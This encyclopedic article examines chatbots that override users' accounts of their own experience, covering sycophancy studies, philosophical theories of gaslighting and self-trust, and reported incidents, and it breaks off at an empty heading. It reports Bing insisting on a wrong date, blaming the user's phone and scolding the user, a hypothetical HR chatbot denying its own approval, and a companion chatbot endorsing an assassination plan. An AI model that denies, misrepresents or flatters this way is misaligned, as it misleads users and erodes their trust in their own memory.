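# Chatbots that override users' accounts of their own experience: gaslighting-like effects, persuasion and loss of self-trust

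## What it means for a chatbot to override a person's own account

A chatbot is a computer program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on very large collections of writing. People ask chatbots for facts and help with work. They also describe things they have experienced, such as a quarrel, a symptom, a news broadcast or an earlier conversation with the same chatbot, and the reply sometimes contradicts their description.

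Some users and researchers call this gaslighting, which means making a person doubt their own memory, perception or judgement without good reason. Writers disagree about whether gaslighting requires intent, and therefore about whether a program can do it. The more cautious term "gaslighting-like effect" describes the same unwarranted self-doubt, whether or not anyone intended it. Neither term applies when a chatbot corrects a real mistake, because the user then has good reason for doubt.

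### Denial, reinterpretation and replacement stories

The contradiction can take three forms. The first is denial, in which the chatbot says that something the user saw or remembers did not happen. For example, a user writes, "The mayor resigned this morning, I watched the speech," and the chatbot answers, "The mayor has not resigned. You may be thinking of a rumour."

In a reinterpretation, the chatbot accepts that an event happened but tells the user what they really felt, meant or misunderstood. For example, a user writes, "My sister mocked me at dinner and it hurt," and the chatbot replies, "It didn't really hurt you. You were tired and already angry with her."

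A replacement story is an account of events, or of the user's life, that the chatbot supplies and keeps asserting when the user doubts it. For example, a user objects, "I never told you I had a brother," and the chatbot replies, "You did, last week, when you described the summer he left home."

In *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI*, Liao, Bellemans and colleagues (2026) extended LINDDUN, a method that helps software engineers look for privacy problems in a system's design, to cover generative AI. One of their test cases was a human resources chatbot that employees could ask about company policy and their remaining leave. They imagined the chatbot telling an employee that their holiday was approved and later denying it had said so, "effectively 'gaslighting' the employee" about whether the earlier conversation took place. They list this under a new heading, "Interference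 with personal decision making", which also includes chatbots that tell people what they want to hear.

This threat is hypothetical, although users have published real transcripts of chatbots denying things. It is a useful example because the facts are clear. The employee read the approval on a screen. If the company kept a log, checking it would quickly settle the matter. Without one, the employee has only a memory to set against a confident denial, and may have already paid for a flight.

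Reinterpretation is harder to establish because no log records a feeling. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (2026) examines software that infers emotions and tells users "you are angry" or "you seem sad". It warns that such labels reach people before they have worked out what they feel, so their right to decide what an emotion means gradually erodes as "a design default", with no open violation to object to. It also cautions against treating more precise measurement as a substitute for the person's own authority. A device could measure a racing pulse perfectly without showing whether the person was frightened or thrilled.

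### What the user knows and the model does not

A chatbot works from the text it receives and, in some products, images, sound or files. When a user reports that a colleague shouted, the chatbot, which did not witness the incident, can draw on general patterns about offices and colleagues but has no independent information about what that colleague did. The user's memory may be wrong, as memories often are, but the chatbot adds no evidence of an error by simply contradicting it.

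The user's position is stronger still when the subject is their own feelings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised November 2026), most philosophers since Descartes have held that knowledge of one's own mental states differs markedly from knowledge of the external world, though they agree on little about what the difference is. One candidate, listed in an earlier version of the entry, is that what people say about their own mental states carries a special authority or presumption of truth. This presumption can fail, as when people discover that they were jealous when they thought they were merely annoyed. But overturning it requires grounds, and a few typed sentences rarely provide them.

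On other matters, the model may well be more reliable than the user. Suppose a woman writes that she has taken six painkillers since breakfast and that this is a safe amount. A model's training text probably includes many medical references that give the recommended dose, so a reply that six tablets is too many gives her a good reason to change her mind about whether the amount is safe. But a reply that she must have miscounted would override her account of how many she took, for which she has evidence and the chatbot has none.

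Public events fall somewhere in between, since a user who reports watching the mayor's speech may have seen the real speech or a fake. A chatbot with a working web search can check. Without one, it could still say that it cannot confirm the report, which does not contradict the user's account.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For any stretch of text, it calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. In a multiple-choice test, researchers can see the probability the model assigns to each answer option, such as A or B, after the word "Answer:".

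Picking the next word usually involves some chance, so the same question can bring different replies on different days. Liao and colleagues trace many of the new threats to this unpredictability. The model also doesn't store earlier messages, so the surrounding application has to resend them with each new request. If the human resources chatbot's application leaves out last month's conversation, the model cannot reconstruct the approval. "I have no record of that" and "I never said that" are then both plausible continuations, though only the first is honest. The basic procedure doesn't check sentences against facts unless the application adds a search or a database look-up.

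Developers first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. The knowledge cutoff is the date when that text ends. A model with a March cutoff has no information about an election in June, and if it answers without searching, it may treat a true report of the result as an error. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on chosen examples or ratings, which shapes how it behaves in conversation and makes it answer questions rather than simply continue text.

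A model produces false sentences as smoothly as true ones because it calculates both in the same way. Training can make this worse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep guessing, like students facing hard exam questions, because the usual training and tests reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people who rate answers for fine-tuning often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model can gain reward by sounding sure.

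Tanesini (2019), in *Virtuous and Vicious Intellectual Self-Trust*, notes that claims tend to feel truer when they are easy to process. This is a sensible rule of thumb, since ease often signals familiarity, and familiar claims are often widely accepted. But it can also make a chatbot's polished prose feel truer to readers, whether or not it is accurate.

### Giving way and holding on

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) separates excessive praise from sycophantic agreement, in which a model drops a correct answer to match the user's view. Earlier studies reviewed in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that a message such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" led chat models to abandon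 a correct answer on 10 to 80% of items, depending on the model and the wording.

Yao and colleagues then tested 13 versions of openly available models at successive stages of training. When the question itself contained a wrong claim, even the base models moved towards it, and they moved further when the claim was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. The tendency to give way when an answer met with an objection was largely absent in base models but present in every fine-tuned one.

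Yielding too easily to users and refusing to budge are separate failures, and the same model can show both. In *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a user's wrong claim, a short passage supporting another answer, or both. They counted adopting the user's claim as sycophancy and keeping the original answer despite the passage as stubbornness. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, adopted the user's claim in 24.5% of cases and followed the passage in only 50.5%. When the claim and passage appeared together, it followed the passage 44.0% of the time and the user 22.5%.

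These passages were false by design, so the "stubborn" answers were true. The test measures whether a model accepts information supplied in the conversation, but provides little evidence about whether it should. Still, the situation is similar when a user tells a model with an old training cutoff about this morning's news, although the news is true.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found a similar mixture with a different method. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city, gave it advice supposedly from a second model, and let it answer again. It changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden, and in 13.1% when that answer remained visible. The models they tested also gave far more weight to advice that contradicted their first answer than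 to advice that agreed with it. Seeing its earlier answer may help a chatbot keep to a denial, since the denial stays in the transcript while the user argues with it. The extra weight given to contradiction helps explain why the chatbot may also suddenly abandon it.

Some arithmetic from Yao and colleagues makes the combination less odd. They define a model's gap as the lead of its own answer *a* over a suggested answer *x*:

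gap = log p(*a*) − log p(*x*)

The push is the amount by which a suggestion reduces that gap. The model can switch to *x* only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. If a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggestion 10%, the gap is about 2.1, and a push of 1.5 doesn't change the answer. At 40% and 30%, the gap is about 0.3, and the same push overturns the answer. The calculation doesn't depend on which answer is true, so the same remark from a user can overturn a weakly held correct answer but fail to overturn a firmly held false one. In conversation, however, firmness gives less protection than the example suggests. When an objection named an alternative, most of the fine-tuned models gave up firmly held answers about as often as weakly held ones.

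A chatbot's response to evidence can also depend on whether the evidence is presented as the user's own view. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, showed four open models a note that supported the right answer to a question they had got wrong. Gemma-3-4B corrected itself in 59.8% of cases when the message introduced the text as a reference note, and in 44.7% when the same text began with "I think". The average correction rate fell in all four models. The questions were about facts and arithmetic, not anyone's own experience, but a person describing what they saw can usually present it only as their own view.

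Training a chatbot to be less sycophantic can also make it worse at correcting its mistakes. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep correct answers under pressure, it yielded 32.9 percentage points less often on a fact-checking set, but its rate of correcting wrong answers from evidence fell by about 50 points. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) also warns that reducing sycophancy risks making models less responsive to context altogether. The trade-off seems avoidable, though. In a method developed by He and colleagues, a model first marks which words in a message are pressure and which are information, and the method then weakens the influence of the pressure and strengthens that of the information. With this method, Qwen3.5-9B adopted wrong claims in 6.0% of cases and followed the passage in 60.2%.

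### Three outcomes in the person

The human resources chatbot's denial could affect the employee in at least three ways. The employee might come to believe that nobody approved the holiday, which is a false belief. They might still believe it was approved but feel less sure, which is lower confidence in a true belief. Or they might start to doubt their memory in general, and still doubt it a month later on unrelated matters. That would be a lasting loss of self-trust, which is a person's reliance on their own memory, perception and reasoning. Accounts of chatbots and gaslighting often fail to distinguish these effects, although evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

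Memory research gives reasons to distinguish remembering an event from believing that it happened. The two usually go together, but a person can have one without the other. *Unringing the bell* cites the psychologist Jean Piaget, who had a vivid childhood memory of his nanny fighting off a kidnapper. As an adult, he learned that the nanny had invented the story. He stopped believing it, but the picture stayed in his mind.

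A denial can also leave a person with a memory they no longer believe. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* (Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments in which people are told that an event took place when it did not, which can produce false beliefs and sometimes false memories. It also describes a study of the reverse, in which participants performed or imagined simple actions and researchers later told them that they had not performed some of the actions they recognised as their own. Participants' belief that they had performed those actions weakened, and some stopped believing it while still remembering the actions. A chatbot's replacement story resembles the first kind of suggestion and its denial resembles the second, so there is no reason to expect both to do the same damage.

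Self-trust is broader than belief in any single event. Tanesini holds that it includes reliance on one's faculties, confidence in one's willpower, and a tendency to feel certain when certainty is due. Her example, taken from the philosopher Karen Jones, is a traveller who cannot stop checking her bag for her passport, even though she remembers putting it there, thinks her memory reliable, and has no false belief. In *The politics of intellectual self-trust*, Jones (2012) describes self-trust as a stance towards one's own thinking that other people help to create and sustain. If Jones is right, a conversational partner that keeps contradicting someone could plausibly weaken their self-trust, though experiments would need to test whether a chatbot counts as such a partner.

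Such experiments need to measure self-trust directly, because people may change their answers without trusting themselves any less. Zhang, Otgaar and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust*, gave 622 people a memory test with pictures. They then falsely told some that they tended to "remember" pictures they had never seen, falsely told others that they tended to forget, and gave the rest no feedback. On a second test, the first group became more reluctant to call a picture familiar, and the second group more willing. But participants' answers to direct questions about how far they expected their memory to fail them did not confirm the expected rise in distrust.

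## Whether something without intentions can gaslight

The word "gaslighting" comes from *Gas Light*, a 1938 play by Patrick Hamilton. When Bella notices the gas lights in her apartment dimming, her husband Jack tells her she cannot trust her perceptions. The lights really do dim, because Jack is searching the apartment above for jewels while Bella thinks he is out. Philosophers more often discuss the 1944 film, where the couple are Paula and Gregory and the jewels are in the attic. Gregory also makes it look as if Paula has been stealing and hiding things, then confronts her with misdeeds she cannot remember because she never committed them. She comes to fear she is going mad.

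In the 1944 film *Gaslight*, Gregory has a motive, lies deliberately and exploits his wife's trust, and she ends up distrusting her own mind. A chatbot might cause the same distrust in a user. Philosophers disagree about which of the other features gaslighting requires, and so about whether causing that distrust is enough.

Philosophers often test their answers on a real case known as Skeptical Peers. In 2010 a woman wrote on the blog *What Is It Like to Be a Woman in Philosophy?* that she had left one field of philosophy in graduate school after many small incidents. When she told fellow students that she felt ostracised or ignored because of her gender, they asked for examples and went through each one to show her that she had misinterpreted it or overreacted. Most of the philosophers discussed here count this as gaslighting, although the post gives no information about what the students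 wanted. The case also resembles a chatbot's reinterpretation of a user's experience more closely than Gregory's plot in *Gaslight* does.

### Accounts that require an aim

Kate Abramson gave the best-known account of gaslighting in a 2014 article. *Communicative Gaslighting* (McDonald, 2024) quotes her view that a gaslighter tries, "consciously or not", to make someone feel that her reactions, perceptions, memories or beliefs are "not just mistaken, but utterly without grounds". In her account, the gaslighter cannot bear disagreement from certain people, so he tries to leave them with no standpoint from which to disagree.

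On Abramson's account, as Spear (2019) explains in *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting*, the gaslighter demands that his target see things his way and uses an open or veiled threat to give her a motive to comply. Abramson's example comes from the 1952 film *Pat and Mike*. Pat is a golfer whose fiancé, Collier, wants her to give up her career. After she narrowly loses a tournament, he says she has worked long enough, asks her to let him take charge, and ends the conversation by opening his newspaper. Her motive to comply is the prospect of losing him, as he offers no evidence that she is a poor judge of her own life.

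In *On Gaslighting* (2024), Abramson treats gaslighting as an interaction between people in which one aims to make the other see herself as incapable of reasoning or perceiving properly. According to the London Review of Books' *I suppose I must have*, she grants that oppressive social structures help gaslighters, but insists that gaslighting is "something people do with those social structures". Bagnoli also defines gaslighting by its aim, which she identifies as domination, in *Normative Isolation* (2023). Manne disagrees, holding in *Moral Gaslighting* that gaslighting can be purely structural, with no individual perpetrator.

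On Abramson's account, the Skeptical Peers case is gaslighting only if the students wanted to undermine the woman, though that desire may be unconscious. McDonald objects that underlying desires are hard to detect, even for the person who has them, so in many cases nobody could establish whether gaslighting had taken place.

The unconscious desire is hard to attribute to chatbots. Training can reward a model for sounding sure, which could look like a hidden wish to win arguments, but a habit of sounding sure is not directed at anyone's standing to object. The same models also often abandon correct answers as soon as a user objects, which would be odd if they could not tolerate dissent. The threat is usually missing too. A companion chatbot that responded coldly to doubts would look more like Collier, though on Abramson's account the coldness would still have to serve an aim.

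People can, however, use a chatbot to gaslight. If an employer instructed its human resources chatbot to deny having approved holidays, so that employees would stop trusting their memories and stop complaining, the employer would be gaslighting them through the chatbot. Abramson's remark about social structures fits this case well.

Spear agrees with most of Abramson's analysis but thinks she neglects evidence and testimony. He argues that a gaslighter wants his victim to accept both a particular claim, such as that she moved the objects, and a general one, that her judgement is unreliable. She will accept the general claim only if she finds him credible. Otherwise, he might still control what she does, but he could not change what she believes about herself.

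Gregory succeeds largely through evidence. Paula trusts him to know how things are, and he manufactures reasons for her to distrust her memory. Abramson had argued that if gaslighting worked through testimony, the threats would have no explanation. Spear answers that threats can cloud a victim's assessment of the evidence, and that false evidence can by itself give her a motive to agree. Abramson seems unpersuaded. A New York Journal of Books review of her book *On Gaslighting* quotes her calling three claims about gaslighting's "epistemic wrongs" (the ways it wrongs people as knowers) "importantly misguided".

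On Spear's own account, a gaslighter attempts to undermine the victim's self-trust in order to gain or keep control over her. He uses manipulation, fabrication and deception, and relies on her trust in him as an equal or an authority. A chatbot without intentions makes no such attempt and seeks no control, so it is not a gaslighter on this account either.

But Spear also describes the victim's position in a way that doesn't depend on what the speaker wants. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers when they are about equally informed, capable and free from bias. Peers usually disagree about something outside themselves, such as how to split a restaurant bill. In gaslighting, they disagree about whether one of them can judge reliably at all, and that person has to weigh her trust in the other against her trust in herself. A user who thinks highly of a chatbot could face the same choice,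 and could be harmed in the same way by trusting the chatbot over themselves.

### A dilemma that needs no plot

*Dilemmatic Gaslighting* (Kirk-Giannini, 2023) defines gaslighting by the choice it forces on the target. If Bella believes her husband, Jack, she must conclude that something is badly wrong with how she forms beliefs about her surroundings. If she doesn't, she must conclude that she cannot trust him, which will probably destroy the marriage. Jack's reasons for speaking make no difference to either consequence.

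Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Gaslighting and Epistemic Competence*, restates his exact conditions. A speaker gaslights a hearer about a claim if and only if:

1. The speaker intentionally communicates the claim to the hearer.
2. The hearer knows, and the speaker could know, that the claim's truth would give her good reason to think she lacks a basic competence in forming beliefs, such as seeing or remembering.
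3. The speaker does not know the claim to be true, and does not know that the hearer lacks this competence.
4. The hearer gives the speaker's word significant weight.

Kirk-Giannini argues that gaslighting requires only the intention to communicate. His main argument is that people recognise the Skeptical Peers case as gaslighting without being told the students' motives. An opponent could object that readers assume a motive, but he argues that the case would still count as gaslighting if it specified that the students dismissed the woman's account out of "perverse contrarianism".

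Without further limits, this kind of dilemma would make nearly every disagreement count as gaslighting, since anyone who is contradicted must either change their mind or conclude that the speaker is wrong. Kirk-Giannini originally relied on the word "basic" to prevent this. A palaeontologist who tells a colleague that her theory of the dinosaurs' extinction is implausible does not gaslight her, because theorising about extinctions is not a basic competence.

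In *Gaslighting and Peer Disagreement* (Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy, 2024), Hill tests that word with two variations on Skeptical Peers. In the first, a woman called Paula relies on her experience, her peers rely on statistical reasoning about her examples, and each side takes the other seriously. If Paula is wrong, she seems to gaslight her peers, since her claim implies that they cannot recognise discrimination. Hill points out that this would be a problem for philosophers who think gaslighting requires intent, which Paula lacks, and for those who think it is something the powerful do to the less powerful. He accepts that Kirk-Giannini can answer that advanced statistical reasoning is not a basic competence.

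Hill uses the other variation to turn that answer against the theory. The peers know that Paula is right, but tell her that women are incapable of the advanced statistics needed to understand her own examples, and she begins to wonder whether they are correct. This looks like a clear case of gaslighting, yet the peers haven't attacked any of her basic competences. Hill also applies Kirk-Giannini's reasoning about motives to competences. If the lack of information about motives in the original blog post shows that motives don't matter, then the post's lack of information about which competence the students were attacking should show that the type of competence doesn't matter either.

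In his reply in the same journal, Kirk-Giannini concedes the point and removes "basic" from his conditions. He now excludes ordinary disagreements by asking how strongly a claim, if true, would count against the hearer's competence. Telling Paula that women cannot do advanced statistics is the strongest possible challenge to her statistical competence. Telling a palaeontologist that her theory is implausible is a weak challenge, because competent palaeontologists are often wrong. But someone who mistakes a large yellow vase for a blue one in ideal conditions probably has faulty eyesight, so telling a person even once that they have the colour wrong is a strong challenge. He leaves open what exactly makes a challenge strong.

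This test separates chatbot replies that otherwise look alike. "You may have misread the third clause of your contract" casts little doubt on the user's competence, since careful people misread contracts. Telling someone who has just watched the mayor's resignation speech that no speech took place is much closer to the vase example. The human resources chatbot's denial falls between them. People with good memories do forget or confuse messages from last month, so a single "I never approved that" is a fairly weak challenge, while "you imagined the whole conversation" is a strong one.

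Kirk-Giannini also considers a milder version of Hill's case, in which the peers merely tell Paula, without explanation, that her reasoning must have gone wrong somewhere. He thinks they are bullshitting in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which means they don't care whether what they say is true. Osler (2025) reports in *Hallucinating with AI* that several writers have also called chatbots' false statements bullshit. When a chatbot tells a user "you must be misremembering", "bullshitting" may be a better description than "gaslighting".

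### Deliberate misrepresentation

McDonald takes a position between these accounts. She defines gaslighting as intentional misrepresentation that functions to undermine someone's trust in their ability to form beliefs. The speaker must intend to mislead but need not intend to damage anyone's self-trust.

Her main subject is gaslighting about language, or "communicative gaslighting". In George Orwell's *Animal Farm*, the animals agree not to sleep in beds. When the ruling pigs move into the farmhouse beds, one of them, Squealer, secretly adds "with sheets" to the written rule. He then tells the other animals that a pile of straw is also a bed, so the rule could never have been against beds. Changing the rule makes them doubt their memory, and redefining "bed" also makes them doubt that they understand language. A chatbot could do something similar by telling the employee that "approved" had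 only ever meant "received".

On McDonald's account, the students in Skeptical Peers gaslighted the woman in the central sense if they knowingly misdescribed the incidents, but not if they sincerely believed what they told her. McDonald requires deliberate misrepresentation partly because people tend to think of gaslighting as blameworthy, and someone who makes an honest and careful mistake may not deserve blame.

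She contrasts this with the view of Paul-Mikhail Catapang Podosky, who thinks people can gaslight in good faith. In his example, a woman reports that a man brushed against her bottom, and a colleague sincerely replies that he is sure it was innocent. Podosky counts this as gaslighting if the reply is likely to make her doubt her interpretation because she belongs to a socially marginalised group. Applied to chatbots, his view implies that the same automated reply could gaslight one user and not another, depending on their social position.

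*Gaslighting as Normative Manipulation: A Norm-Relative Success Account* (Rosenhagen, 2026) treats gaslighting as manipulation, judging by its title, and the word "success" suggests that a failed attempt would not count. Applying such an account to a chatbot would raise the question of whether manipulation requires intent, on which philosophers also disagree.

### The conditions applied to a chatbot

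Kirk-Giannini's account seems the easiest to apply to chatbots, but his conditions assume a speaker with a mind. The first requires the speaker to communicate a claim intentionally. A language model calculates probable words, and it is doubtful that this counts as intending to tell anyone anything. Users still read "The mayor has not resigned" as an assertion and respond to it as one. The chatbot is testifying if testimony requires only words that a reader can reasonably take as information, but perhaps not if someone must take responsibility for them. The company that operates the chatbot might do so, although nobody there wrote or read the sentence.

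The requirement about competence is easier to meet. A user can usually see what a denial would imply about their eyesight or memory, and the speaker need only be in a position to know that implication. Many models could state it if asked, though whether that counts as knowing is again disputable.

The rule about the speaker's knowledge is meant to exempt people who correct others on good grounds, such as a doctor who knows that a patient's memory is failing. If a chatbot has no beliefs, it never knows anything in this sense, so the exemption never applies to it. Suppose a user uploads a clear photograph of a blue vase and insists that the vase is yellow. A chatbot that correctly answers "blue" would meet this condition for gaslighting just as easily as one that was wrong. To apply the account sensibly to chatbots, one would have to replace knowledge with something a program can have, such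 as a reliable process with access to the relevant facts.

The remaining condition is the weight users give to what the chatbot says, which varies by person and subject. Someone who consults the chatbot about everything probably meets this condition, but someone who treats it as a toy does not.

A chatbot cannot gaslight on any account that requires a real intention, even just the intention to communicate, but with these adjustments it could do something that shares the structure of gaslighting. Ryder (2026), in *A diagnostic hierarchy of epistemic betrayal in large language models*, avoids this difficulty by using the term "epistemic betrayal", which she defines as selecting and managing misleading outputs when more transparent ones were available and the user depended on the system. Her definition does not refer to mental states. The human resources chatbot that writes "I never said that",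 when it could have written "I have no record of that", comes close to meeting it.

### What rejecting a chatbot's word costs

Kirk-Giannini's informal description of the dilemma includes damage to a relationship, but his four conditions do not mention it. This omission hardly matters among people, because those whose word carries weight in personal matters are often friends, partners or colleagues. But a user may give a chatbot's answers great weight, as with an encyclopaedia, and still be able to reject them without damaging a personal relationship.

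Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, give a reason to think that little is ever at stake personally in disbelieving a chatbot. They argue that chatbots imitate the way people talk but lack the moral and rational capacities that respect between persons requires. When Bella disbelieves Jack, she accuses him of something, and he can resent the accusation or deserve it. If these philosophers are right, disbelieving a chatbot wrongs nobody, and users who treat it as a person owed that consideration compromise their own dignity.

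Osler gives reasons to think the harm can nevertheless feel real. She starts from distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can span a person and the tools or people they rely on. The standard example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps addresses in a notebook that serves as his memory. Osler imagines an Otto who relies on a chatbot instead. When he asks for his favourite places in New York, its answer includes an invented "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", and perhaps a generated photograph of him standing in it. He might then seem to remember a visit that never happened.

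A chatbot differs from a notebook because it also acts as a conversational partner, or "quasi-Other". People rely on others to confirm what is real. Osler, for example, asks her partner whether he also hears a ringing noise, to find out whether it is her tinnitus. She writes that if someone denied seeing the mug in front of her, she would have to question either her own perception or their ability to understand each other, which is very nearly Kirk-Giannini's dilemma. Osler thinks chatbots can take over some of this confirming role, even for users who know that no person is there, though more for someone talking about their day than for someone asking for code.

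In Osler's main cases, however, the chatbot confirms what the user believes rather than denying it. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, who believed he was a trained assassin, discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a companion chatbot, which told him the plan was wise. Osler also observes that chatbots tend to accept a user's description of their life because they have no independent way to check it. If a user asks how to recover an inheritance that their mother has hidden in a Swiss vault, Claude offers suggestions without asking whether the inheritance exists. On her account, chatbots should agree too readily with users about their private lives more often than they contradict them. But someone used to that agreement may feel it more sharply when the chatbot stops agreeing.

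In *Folie à 1*, presented at a workshop listed by the German university FAU (2025), the philosopher Jakob Ohlhorst gives the chatbot a smaller role. The title plays on *folie à deux*, a delusion that one person passes to another. Ohlhorst argues that users who think they trust a language model are only trusting themselves, and that the model's resemblance to an agent hides this. He concludes that people should stop speaking of trust in language models and avoid acting as if they trusted them.

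Ohlhorst's argument fits Chail's case well, since the chatbot mostly repeated his own story back to him and endorsed it. It fits less easily when a chatbot denies what a user remembers. An employee who gives up a true memory because a chatbot contradicted it is not simply trusting herself, because the contradiction came from outside. The argument could perhaps still cover her if she is trusting her own judgement that the chatbot is reliable over her own judgement that she read the approval. If so, she can reject the denial by thinking less of the tool, without concluding that anyone has betrayed her.

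Osler's account explains why users may not experience the choice that way, and the two views are compatible on this point. The program does not suffer when a user stops believing it, but the user may lose a source of reassurance. In the human resources case, an employee who rejects what the chatbot says also has to take the matter up with her employer.

Robin Stern, who wrote *The Gaslight Effect*, distinguishes gaslighting behaviour from a gaslighting relationship. She lists manipulation, a power dynamic and a need to control as components of gaslighting. In one user's two-hour conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, she finds concrete examples of the behaviour but not an abusive relationship, partly because the conversation had a definite end. By her distinction, a single conversation can contain gaslighting behaviour, but a gaslighting relationship requires a longer history.

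### When a contradiction should change someone's mind

Every account of gaslighting needs some standard for when self-doubt is reasonable. Spear holds that people are entitled to trust their own faculties by default, even though nobody can prove those faculties reliable without using them. Evidence can still defeat that trust. Some evidence suggests that a belief is false, as when a historian tells someone that the French Revolution began in 1789, not 1778. Other evidence removes a belief's support, as when someone learns that the website where they read the date is full of errors. If a user believes that a mayor has resigned, a chatbot could offer the first kind by showing that the city still lists the same mayor, and the second by showing that the video of the resignation was fake. A bare denial offers neither, unless the chatbot has been reliable enough on such questions for its denial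 to count as evidence.

Spear adds that people should conclude their judgement is broadly unreliable only on evidence, never because agreeing would save a friendship or end a painful argument. Someone who accepts that all their judgement is faulty can no longer rely on their judgement that giving in was wise. Under this rule, people can still defer on particular matters, for example to someone with better eyesight. Spear also draws on the philosopher Robert Pasnau, who argues that self-trust is valuable in itself, so people may sometimes keep a belief when a peer's disagreement would otherwise count against it.

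Probability theory can show how far confidence in a single memory should fall. Suppose the employee is 95% sure that the chatbot approved her holiday, which is odds of 19 to 1. The chatbot now denies it. Assume that it can read the company's log, is right about such questions 90% of the time, and makes its errors independently of hers. If her memory is correct, the chance of a denial is 10%, and if her memory is wrong, the chance is 90%. The rule for updating is:

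new odds = old odds × (chance of a denial if she is right ÷ chance of a denial if she is wrong)

This gives odds of 19 × (0.10 ÷ 0.90), or about 2.1 to 1, so her confidence should fall to about 68%. She should still think she is probably right, but she has good reason to check.

If the chatbot cannot see the log or the earlier conversation, its denial is equally likely whether or not the approval took place, so the odds remain 19 to 1 and she should stay 95% sure. This holds however accurate the chatbot is on other subjects, because answering 90% of history questions correctly doesn't show that a model can report a conversation it cannot read. Kirk-Giannini suggests that before challenging someone's account of their own life, people should ask whether they are in a position to know better. A chatbot that has only the user's message usually isn't in that position.

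A repeated denial can lower the employee's confidence more than it should. Suppose the chatbot does have access and gives the same denial when she asks again. If she treats the second denial as independent evidence, she divides the odds by nine again, to about 0.23 to 1, or 19% confidence. She would now think she probably imagined the approval, although she has learned almost nothing since the first denial. Work by Kumaran and colleagues suggests that a chatbot that can see its first denial is more likely to repeat it. If it would repeat a mistaken denial as reliably as a correct one, the repetition carries no information and her confidence should stay at 68%.

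In practice, a repeated denial might provide a little evidence. If the chatbot repeated 95% of its correct denials but only 80% of its mistaken ones, a second denial would lower her confidence from 68% to 64%. Starting a new conversation hides the earlier answer from the chatbot, but the same model reading the same faulty log would probably make the same error. Looking at the log herself, or asking the manager who handled the request, would be much closer to consulting a second witness.

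Even the justified drop to 68% applies to only one memory. If she has 100 such memories, each 95% likely to be correct, and the denial bears only on the one about the holiday, her average confidence across them should fall from 95% to about 94.7%. She would need far more evidence to justify distrusting her memory in general. Spear's example is a person whom doctors diagnose with early Alzheimer's disease, and whose friends and family can point to particular recent lapses. Even this person, he argues, should distrust their memory only as far as the lapses and the diagnosis support.

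## Transcripts and first-hand reports

Since early 2023, users and journalists have published conversations in which people had to decide whether to believe a chatbot or themselves. The chatbot denied something the user knew, or kept up an invented story when asked whether it was true.

A transcript can show that a chatbot overrode a user's account, and the order in which things were said. To study how often this happens, researchers have used large collections of posts and conversations, because few people post screenshots of ordinary exchanges, such as a chatbot giving the right date. The cause is also hard to determine from a transcript, since a reply depends on the model, the product's settings and everything earlier in the conversation, and readers usually see only some of this. A single case also can't establish what the person would have believed without the chatbot, although the details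 sometimes give a strong hint.

### Bing and the year 2022

In February 2023 Microsoft began letting people on a waiting list try a new version of its Bing search engine. It included a chatbot that used technology from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. One early user, who posts on Reddit as Curious_Evolver, asked where the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. The user was looking for a cinema in Blackpool, England (Pringle, 2023, *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say*). Bing replied that the film was not out yet and would open on December 16, 2022. When the user asked for the date, Bing correctly answered February 12, 2023.

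These answers contradicted each other. When the user pointed this out, Bing stood by its false claim about the film and changed the date, which had been correct. It said it had meant February 12, 2022, and that the user would have to wait about ten months.

Willison's weblog post *Bing* (2023) reproduces long extracts from what followed. Bing suggested checking the date on a device and added, "Please trust me, I'm Bing, and I know the date." When the user answered that their phone showed 2023, Bing suggested that the phone had the wrong settings or a virus. As the user kept objecting, Bing moved from the date to the user's conduct, in effect calling them unreasonable, stubborn and not a good user. It finally offered three options: admit the mistake and apologise, stop arguing, or start a new conversation with a better attitude. The user could choose either of the first two by clicking a button.

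The user could check a calendar, and nothing in the extracts suggests that they ever doubted it. The exchange is a clear case of denial without a visible gaslighting-like effect. The only record of it is a set of screenshots. Willison considered whether they were a prank, but thought they were genuine because they matched other users' reports and the account's history looked normal. The Microsoft spokesperson whom Pringle quotes did not dispute the replies and said the company expected mistakes during the preview.

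A few days later, Microsoft offered a partial explanation in *The new Bing & Edge*, writing that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model and that it sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. The conversation's length may have contributed to the scolding, but the false claim about the film came in one of the first replies, and the user stayed fairly polite throughout. Microsoft then restricted interactions with the chatbot, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses*.

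Although a phone's calendar had not changed Bing's position on the date, Bing could also give way very quickly. Another user asked whether it remembered their previous conversation, which the product had deleted. Bing said yes, offered to recall it, and displayed an empty box. When the user remarked that the box was empty, Bing immediately agreed and wrote at length about having lost its memory.

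### Gemini 3 and the evidence from 2025

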